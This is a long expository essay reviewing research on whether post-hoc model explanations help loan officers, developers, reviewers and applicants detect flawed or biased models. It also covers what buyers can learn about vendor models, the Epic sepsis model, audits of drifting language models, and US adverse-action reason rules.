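Wang and colleagues knew which words to examine. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that explanations would also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a false cue to every training picture of one class. The cue was a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one case, every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty carried a hospital's tag.

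The researchers confirmed that the flawed models relied on the cues by adding the cues to other pictures. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the cue changed its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time. In the sound models they trained for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time. They then examined three kinds of explanation: maps of the important parts of a picture, scores for how much a model relied on a user-defined concept, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

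When the researchers looked for a particular visible cue, the maps and the concept scores could find it, though they were less effective for the blurred background. When the researchers applied the methods to ordinary pictures without the cue, as someone who did not know about it would, none reliably distinguished a flawed model from a sound one. For example, a map of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot highlight the tag. The maps also sometimes suggested that a sound model relied on a cue it did not use.

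Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some saw one of the three kinds of explanation and others saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues. None of the explanations helped people who had no warning recognise a flawed model. Even among those who were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only if the cue was visible.

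These results seem to conflict with the wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, but the students in that experiment had a much easier task than finding a cue that might not appear in any of the pictures. They saw pictures that contained the false cue, snow, and explanations that marked it.

A lender looking for an unknown proxy has one advantage over the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study, which is that the proxy is present in every file. Every applicant lives in some district, so comparing attributions between groups can rank district first even if no one suspected it. This works less well if the proxy is a combination of inputs. If five inputs act together, Shapley values would divide the gap among them, so each might look minor, and none would be a proxy by itself. The lender would still see the full gap by counting approvals, but would have to work out from the five small numbers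 that the inputs belonged together.

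## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right models

An explanation that correctly exposes a proxy does little good if the person reading it approves the model anyway. Explanations help only if they lead readers to trust sound models more and flawed models less. The wolf and husky experiment used only a bad model, so it could not test whether explanations increase trust in sound ones.

### Higher trust and appropriate reliance

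Trust is an attitude, so many researchers measure reliance instead, meaning whether people follow a model's recommendations. Definitions of appropriate reliance vary, as the review *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) uses a common definition, under which people rely on a model appropriately when they follow its correct recommendations and override its incorrect ones.

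Suppose a model gives a loan officer 100 recommendations to approve or refuse applicants, and 80 are right. The invented figures below compare her decisions when she gets no explanation, an explanation that only makes her trust the model more, and an explanation that helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

| | No explanation | Raises trust only | Improves reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
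| Recommendations followed | 70 | 88 | 76 |
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 | 88 |

The explanation that only raises trust still gives her 6 more correct decisions, because the model is usually right, but she catches only 4 of its mistakes instead of 10. An experiment that counted only correct decisions would record this as a success. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review, raises this doubt about the studies in which explanations improved performance. It also reports that in many studies explanations made people's reliance on the model less appropriate.

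### What explanations add to a recommendation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the largest recent summary of the evidence, combines the results of 27 articles. People who had a model's recommendations with explanations did much better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. That puts the average person with help ahead of about 70% of those without it. Adding explanations to the recommendations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over recommendations alone, which puts the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of those who had only the recommendations.

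Even that average may be too high. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious weaknesses in design or reporting, and 0.05 in the soundest ones. When Haag left out the weakest studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. These figures measure how well people did the task, not how often they followed wrong advice.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and then to reconsider after seeing a model's answer. About half also saw SHAP values. The researchers had altered some of the model's inputs to make it give wrong answers. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

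People who found the model more transparent switched more often in both directions. They also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were correlated with accepting more wrong answers. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not these attitudes. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was 0.11, which could easily occur by chance with 200 people. The study suggests how explanations might mislead people, but it is weak evidence that they did.

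People also make mistakes when they can read the model itself, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the whole problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, a linear regression with two or eight inputs, and others did not.

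In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-input black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this amount in the model's formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

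Schoeffer and colleagues studied fairness by asking 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones followed gender stereotypes, labeling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty", and the other used words related to gender, such as "husband". For one group of participants, LIME highlighted the words that influenced the first model, and for another group, the words that influenced the second. A third group saw no explanation.

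The explanations did not make people more accurate. People were right 59.5% of the time without highlighting, 56.9% when job-related words were highlighted and 58.0% when gendered words were highlighted, and these differences could be due to chance. But people rated the model that used job-related words as much fairer than the one that used gendered words (3.53 out of 5, against 2.54), even though both models made exactly the same mistakes.

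These opinions affected how often people overrode the model's recommendations. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52%, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%, but the sceptics were no better at choosing which ones to override. People who saw gendered words became more willing to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one, which cut one of the gaps in errors between men and women from about 19 percentage points to 10. Job-related words widened the same gap. The explanations moved mistakes from one group to another without reducing their number, and the direction depended on which words the model used. Fairwashing could therefore change people's decisions as well as their opinions.

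### Developers and reviewers

Most of these experiments put people in the position of a loan officer, who decides individual cases with a model's advice. Other people need explanations for different purposes: a developer wants to find and repair faults, a reviewer has to decide whether the organisation should use the model at all, and an applicant has to decide whether to challenge one result.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for faults in a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP and others used the curves of an additive model. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. One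 who did not find it suspicious said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

On average, the data scientists noticed two or three of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The data scientists rated their own understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular, including one who admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were.

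The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but only 5.6% could accurately describe the score in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood it completely. Some expected the tools to check automatically for unfair outcomes, which neither could do.

The survey also asked whether the model was ready for use, which is close to the decision that matters most to a reviewer. About two-thirds of participants thought it was, despite the planted problems. The researchers had scrambled the explanation displays for roughly half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did.

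Explanations rarely helped people in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment recognise a flawed model, and their task was similar to that of a bank's reviewers. The reviewers might do better because they answer for their decisions and, unlike people filling in a survey, can ask for documents and further tests.

### People refused credit

An applicant has an advantage over both because she knows her own circumstances. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested which explanations help applicants challenge mistakes. The researchers asked 8,860 adults to imagine being each of five applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision.

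Each participant got one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second showed only the inputs the algorithm used, how important each was and the direction of its effect. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. For each decision, the table shows how many people judged it correctly with the simplest explanation, and the change in percentage points with each of the others.

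| Decision | Data list | Input importance | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on a false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied too much on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant inputs | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

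Explaining the inputs helped slightly when the algorithm had used false data, such as a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. But it made people much worse at recognising faulty reasoning, as when the algorithm refused someone with an income of £280,000 because it never took income into account. The people who saw the exact rule were the least likely to object to that refusal.

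Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the algorithm worked checked whether it had followed its own logic, not whether that logic made sense. They caution that they did not design the experiment to test this. Explaining the inputs also made people more confident. Of the people given the simplest explanation, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% of the other groups, who were worse at it overall. A lender that asked its customers which explanation they preferred would probably choose the wrong one.

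The study lacked a group that saw no explanation, and it included only one example of each kind of mistake. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it conflicted with their own simplified model of missed payments, but a real lender might have other reasons to refuse. They also tested no wrong approvals, so an explanation could have scored well just by making people suspicious of refusals. The data list probably did more than that, since 94% of the people who saw it accepted the correct refusal.

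### Poor displays and untrained readers

A defender of explanations could blame these failures on bad displays and untrained readers, and the later apartment experiments support the point about displays. In the third, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price every apartment before seeing the model. People who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those shown it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. The researchers think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

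However, the note removed a disadvantage of the formula without giving it an advantage over the black box. A lender could also add such notes without explaining its model, since a program can flag unusual applications from the data alone.

The type of display may matter too. Kaur and colleagues found that people read the additive model's displays more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. However, the two tools explained different models, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which developed the additive one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which only examples of similar cases improved people's overall performance. But Haag found no type that was reliably better. The average gain over recommendations alone was 0.11 standard deviations for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences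 could be due to chance. When Cau and Spano compared local and global explanations for loan approval and job screening, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both tasks.

There is less evidence on whether training helps. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that expertise helps, but experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways, and some of them still approved the model on intuition. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners who tried a new explanation tool. Most used it successfully but struggled with some background concepts, and the paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experts. Neither study compared trained and untrained people, so we can't tell from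 them how much training would improve decisions.

Explanations seem most useful when readers can check them against something they already know. More than nine in ten people in the British study caught the false debt record, because they could compare it with the applicant's profile. Vasconcelos and others, cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, argue that an explanation's effect on reliance depends on how much easier it makes checking the recommendation. A list of importance scores shows which inputs mattered, but readers usually have to work out for themselves whether those inputs should have mattered.

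A lender can test whether explanations, with its own displays and training, lead its loan officers to trust the model at the right times. It could give the officers the model's recommendations for past borrowers, some with explanations and some without, and count how many right recommendations they follow and how many wrong ones they override. The test requires data on whether those borrowers repaid, because the lender uses it to determine which recommendations were wrong.

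## What can be explained about a self-built model and a vendor's model

A lender can run that test as easily with a model it bought as with one it built, because the test uses only the model's recommendations. But if the loan officers do badly and the lender wants to know more about the model, what it can learn depends on who built the model and, if a vendor did, how much access the vendor allows.

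### What each kind of access permits

A reviewer with good records can answer many questions about a machine-learning model by reading, before anyone runs it. According to FinRegLab, banks start a review by asking whether the training data are accurate and resemble the people the model will score. They look at the target, for example whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within the first 24 months of the loan, and ask why the developers chose it. They check how the developers defined each input and whether it is plausibly connected to default. They also ask why the developers chose, for example, a neural network over a simpler model.

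Documents also help an auditor decide what to test. Casper and colleagues give the example that knowing a system was trained on data from an unrepresentative group suggests particular social biases to look for. An auditor who can see the developer's own test results can spend her time on different tests. Full records of training and testing are much more useful for this than a short summary. But documents can be wrong. The description of COMPAS, for example, seems to have been wrong about the effect of age.

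Query access adds evidence of what the model does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the results of querying a system must match its behaviour in practice, since they come from the system itself. A buyer with query access can compare approval rates, change a group marker, and run LIME, Kernel SHAP or a search for counterfactuals. It can also vary one input and plot the score. FinRegLab describes reviewers who give the same applicant no bankruptcies, then one, then two, and check that her predicted risk rises each time.

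Cost can be an obstacle to explaining a vendor's model. LIME queries the model 5,000 times by default, so a vendor that charged ten cents a score would bill the lender $500 to explain one refusal.

Testing a model through queries also has limits that money does not remove. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the tester thinks of. Queries can show that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can show that there is none unless the tester can assume something about the model. If the product has a filter that blocks some outputs, she cannot study the model and the filter separately. When she finds a fault, she learns little about how to correct it.

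Documents can sometimes supply the missing assumption. In the earlier example of a secret income cut-off, ten queries were enough only because the auditor already knew the form of the model.

With full access, people can look for causes and test repairs. They can remove census blocks, retrain the model and see how the gap between groups changes. They can also look for mistakes in the training data and use explanation methods that need the model's internal calculations. But people can have access to a model's internals without knowing how it was developed. A company that downloads an open neural network has every weight but may know very little about the training data.

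| Task | Access needed | Self-built model | Vendor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the purpose, target and data sources | Documents | Yes, if the developers kept good records | As far as the vendor's documents go |
| Compare approval and error rates between groups | Records of decisions, group data and, for errors, true outcomes | Yes | Yes, for the buyer's own cases |
| Change one input and compare the scores | Query access | Yes | If the vendor accepts invented cases |
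| Run LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search | Query access and background data | Yes | If the vendor allows enough queries |
| Check the training data and how the developers recorded the target | Training data | Yes | Usually only the vendor can |
| Retrain without an input, or search for a fairer model | Code and training data | Yes | Usually only the vendor can |
| Read the code and weights | Full access | Yes, though a complex model may still be impossible to follow | Usually only the vendor can |

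The buyer is at its greatest disadvantage when it wants to repair a model, because it cannot train alternative models the way the automated searches in Blattner and Spiess's study did. It can change vendors, move the cut-off if it receives a score and not just a decision, or ask the vendor to train alternatives.

### What vendors disclose

Many small banks and credit unions buy even their logistic regressions from vendors, according to FinRegLab. Under US banking rules, a bank is still responsible for tasks it outsources, and the same review standards apply whether the bank or a vendor built the model.

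Vendors vary widely in what they tell lenders. Some provide extensive documentation to help small lenders meet their obligations. Others describe their approach only in general terms, to protect their intellectual property and keep information from competitors. Lenders have long accepted such general descriptions from the national providers of credit scores.

A general description leaves out things a lender needs to know. Without the source code, the lender may be unable to tell how the vendor tried to reduce bias, or whether that method suits the lender's own obligations. The lender needs enough information about the relationships in the model to defend the predictions, and must be sure it can give refused applicants proper reasons. It also has to know that the vendor was entitled to use the data. Sometimes the vendor cannot disclose everything, because it bought some of the data or analysis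 from another company under a contract that restricts sharing.

More disclosure would not help every buyer. FinRegLab notes that a lender that buys a model because it lacks expertise often needs that same expertise to check the model. A community bank given 300 pages on how a boosted-tree model was trained might have nobody who could judge them. Many vendors also sell tools that explain models, and buyers need to check these too because their quality varies. One proposal is for banks to validate each tool as a separate model, but FinRegLab warns that this could be especially burdensome for small institutions.

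Companies have also argued that outsiders do not need more access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for measuring accuracy, since a tester can count a model's mistakes without reading its code. But it is a poor argument for keeping the training data and development records secret, because outputs alone seldom show why a model makes its mistakes.

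### Relying on the vendor's explanation

A vendor may offer explanations instead of access to its model. For example, it might send the lender a list of the five inputs that mattered most to each refusal. Whether the lender should rely on these explanations depends partly on what the vendor has to gain.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when developers look for faults in their own model or a company works with doctors on a tool for detecting skin cancer. In an adversarial setting, the people who give and receive the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan does not want to help the applicant prove discrimination, so it has no incentive to give her real insight into its model.

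Bordt and colleagues put the developer and the user of a model on the same side because their interests usually align. The interests of a vendor and its customer align only partly. Both want accurate predictions, but the vendor also wants to win the contract, and after the sale it could lose other customers if it admitted that its model disadvantaged black applicants. The buyer should therefore expect cooperation on accuracy and be more careful about bias.

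An interested party can supply misleading explanations, and a buyer may be unable to prove them wrong, because a complex model has no single correct explanation to compare them with. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a model made of many decision trees agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even when their predictions for a patient agreed.

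They advise an outside examiner to ignore the explanations and test the model. They write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." The examiner must be able to query the model to check whether the explanations have anything to do with it, and if she can query it, she can measure approval and error rates directly on cases she has chosen.

Full access would not change this advice. The examiner could confirm that the company had run a standard explanation method with sensible settings, but she could not say that the result was the correct explanation. If she had the time and staff, she could run stronger tests, such as retraining the model. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models that people can read directly, although they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

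A vendor's explanation can still be useful to a buyer that does not know what to test. If it includes the applicant's nearest branch, the buyer can investigate whether the branch is acting as a proxy, which it might not otherwise have thought to do. An explanation that includes nothing suspicious does not show that the model has no such problem. The buyer can also run LIME or SHAP itself. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and carries them out.

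### How much an auditor has to see

Applicants and campaign groups usually cannot query the model, but they could pool the decisions and explanations that people received and look for contradictions. If the lender told Dana that it refuses applicants like her because of their high utilisation, they could look for similar people whom it approved. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases this would take.

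They define a local explanation as a simple rule, $g_x$, together with a region, $R_x$, of cases around the applicant $x$ where the rule is supposed to match the model $f$. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ is another applicant, drawn at random. The auditor chooses how much error to tolerate, perhaps 10%, and wants to estimate how many of the explanations have a larger error.

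To do this, she needs to see other people in the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases she needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of all applicants who fall into the smallest region. With too few cases, her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some models and explanations. A pool of 10,000 cases will include about ten people to compare Dana with if the region around her contains one applicant in a thousand, but probably nobody if it contains one in a million.

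The regions can shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. In one constructed example, any explanation that is a weighted sum either disagrees with the model for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the cases, where $d$ is the number of inputs. That limit is one case in 19,683 with ten inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

The example is artificial, and real credit data may pose less of a problem. The researchers say that rules which hold for a whole range of cases can be checked when a table has few inputs. Their theorems also leave out SHAP, because a list of Shapley values does not specify which other applicants it is supposed to describe. This is not an advantage for SHAP, since it leaves the auditor with nothing definite to check. An explanation that passed the check would not necessarily be trustworthy, because it could match the model's decisions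 and still mislead people in some other way.

A buyer with query access is much better off than the auditor in these theorems, who cannot choose which cases to examine. The buyer can invent a hundred applicants who closely resemble Dana and submit them all, if it can make them realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no way for people who have only their own refusals and explanations to be sure that a model with many inputs deserves trust. They want a third-party auditor with more access to check the model.

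### Epic's sepsis model

A buyer with suitable data of its own can check a vendor's accuracy claims without any explanation of the model. The best-documented case is a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, a type of model that people can often read, but it was proprietary.

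Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and calls this "substantially worse" than Epic's own result. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

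Both sides may have calculated correctly. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had measured how well its model predicted sepsis under a definition that relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to hospitals and patients.

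The first version's accuracy also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not rely on either the Michigan result or Epic's.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the poor results, including the definition of sepsis and the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order may come too late to be useful. Epic could have disclosed both facts in a short document without revealing the formula. A doctor who read the document might have asked the right questions before the hospital switched the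 model on.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a boosted-tree model that learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. It is harder to interpret than the first version but more accurate. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests at three sites gave 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were a fair guide.

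They were not enough to set up the model, though. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The table shows the score at which each health system would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
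| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have missed more patients than it expected. Even with the right score, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally and plan for false alarms. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

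### A changed model under the same name

A vendor that runs a model on its own computers can change it after the buyer has tested it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how such changes affect fairness audits of large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Many companies use these models over the internet and pay for each call.

Facchini asked the models to act as a venture capital fund. Each call contained a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university to suggest a different gender, origin and level of education. A full run used each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times. Facchini made 248,400 calls in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

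Only one of the four models in the first round, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. The instructions sent to it were identical, character for character. The table shows some of the differences in the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, compared with others | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
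| Female founder, compared with male | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). If an auditor had reported in 2025 that the model favoured French founders, that finding would no longer have been true in 2026.

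The evidence for any single effect is weaker, because none of the nine changes was statistically significant under the stricter test, which accounts for the small number of founder names and for testing nine effects at once. Facchini also formed the hypothesis after collecting the data. The cause is unknown. OpenAI says that it adjusts its computing infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but no document shows that such a change caused this result. The 2025 records also lack the version information returned by the model.

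Replacing a model had clearer effects. The newer models from the same four developers also favoured founders from elite universities, but in every case the pattern of effects differed significantly from the older model's. (Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not argue that the preference is unfair.) With DeepSeek's models, the gap in the amount given to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A buyer that repeated only the first measurement would have concluded that the preference was fading.

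Buyers may hear about such changes late or not at all. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a standard model, but each gave three months for a model in the study. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google promises no fixed period for its stable models. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one of its models to a newer one. It announced this in its online list of changes, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have been told. New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and a vendor's model could change in that time.

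An organisation that runs a model on its own computers does not have this problem, because nobody else can change the model. This is true of both a self-built credit model and a downloaded open language model.

### What buyers can do, and what it costs

A buyer can most easily obtain access by asking before it signs the contract. It can ask what the model was trained to predict, which inputs it uses, where the training data came from and how the model performed for each group in the vendor's tests. It can also ask for the right to test the model on invented cases and to be warned of changes. Getting these terms takes bargaining power, which a large bank has and a credit union mostly lacks. Bank supervisors accept that a bank may not get everything it wants from a vendor, and their guidance lets it use other sources of information, add its own monitoring or choose a different vendor. Small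 banks may also investigate a vendor together, within the limits of antitrust law, although each remains responsible for its own decision.

Local testing does not depend on the vendor's explanations, but it takes data and time. At MetroHealth, 2.2% of hospital visits involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need almost eleven months, or about 4,500 visits, to see 100 cases. It can run the model silently in the meantime so that false alarms do not disturb anyone. A lender can score past borrowers instead of waiting for new loans to default, if it has kept all the information the model requires. Neither test will reveal much about small groups, and an organisation without a data scientist may have to pay someone to run it.

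To explain what causes a model's behavior, somebody has to see its training data and inner workings. Casper and colleagues think independent auditors could do this without exposing trade secrets, and they describe technical, physical and legal protections. The vendor could let auditors run programs on the model remotely without being able to copy it, and auditors could first develop those programs on a mock version of the model and data. Alternatively, auditors could work at the vendor's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts could require auditors to keep what they see confidential, and the law could forbid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the United States.

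These arrangements would be expensive. Researchers are still working on remote systems that are secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit, and on-site work requires travel and secure rooms. Someone would also have to settle disputes when a vendor objected to a request. Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a system built by a large team might be very difficult or impossible in practice, even with all the code and data. A small buyer could not pay for such an audit, so it makes more sense for a vendor with hundreds of customers to commission one and share the results. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state in every audit what access they had and which methods they used, because readers cannot interpret the result otherwise.

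Certification would let more customers share the work of reviewing a vendor. FinRegLab describes a proposal, supported by some vendors, for a standard-setting organisation to review vendors' technology and controls periodically so that each customer would not have to. Federal regulators could also supervise vendors directly. Their examiners may be able to see information that a vendor would not show a potential client, and they might notice when many lenders depend on the same flawed method. But supervisors usually keep their findings confidential, so a buyer might learn only that the vendor is under supervision. A certificate also cannot replace a local test, because a central reviewer would have needed data from both Michigan and Emory to tell Michigan to set its alert score at 14 and Emory to set its score at 37.

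For models that change, Facchini recommends that every response state which version produced it, and that buyers use a fixed version where the provider offers one. A retirement notice, a redirection or a change in the version record should lead to a new audit. Buyers should also keep their exact instructions and scoring rules so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in their own test. All this adds work, and buyers can't choose when to do it. A fixed version postpones the work only until the provider retires it. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested, and any company still using it will have to choose a replacement and test it from the beginning.

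## Who must explain a decision made with a vendor's model

Besides testing a replacement model, a company must consider its separate legal duties to give reasons to the person affected, to check that the model works, and not to discriminate. People often refer to these together as a legal requirement of explainability, but only the duty to give reasons always calls for an explanation. American lenders have this duty whether they built or bought the model, while in the European Union it can fall on the vendor.

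### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that turns down a consumer generally has to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which contains the rule and the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason. It also may not say only that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

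The rule otherwise requires little. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that Dana's was too short, and does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Under the joint model, her notice could list her number of credit cards and her utilisation, but it would not tell her that changing either one would have been enough.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Suppose the system gives points for four inputs, applicants need 100 points to pass, and one applicant gets 80.

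| Input | Refused applicant | Average of applicants who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Late payments | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Income | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 101 | 112 |

If the lender compares her with the people who only just passed, the main reason for her rejection is utilisation, where she is 10 points behind. If it compares her with all applicants, the main reason is length of residence, where she is 11 points behind. The commentary allows either method, and any other that produces substantially similar results.

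For an additive model like this one, comparing her with the average applicant gives the same numbers as SHAP with an average baseline. A boosted-tree model has no separate points for each input, so the lender needs an explanation method to produce them. Whether that method is faithful then matters legally as well as technically. For example, a lender that used the conditional version of SHAP might give as a reason an input the model does not use. That would break the rule, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored.

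The rule makes no exception for a model that the lender bought. When a lender relies on a credit score, another law may require it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. The factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for a different reason.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets an intermediary send the notice when a person applies to several lenders through it. A lender is not liable for the intermediary's error if the lender supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This would not protect a lender that passed on false reasons from its vendor, because the information it supplied would be inaccurate.

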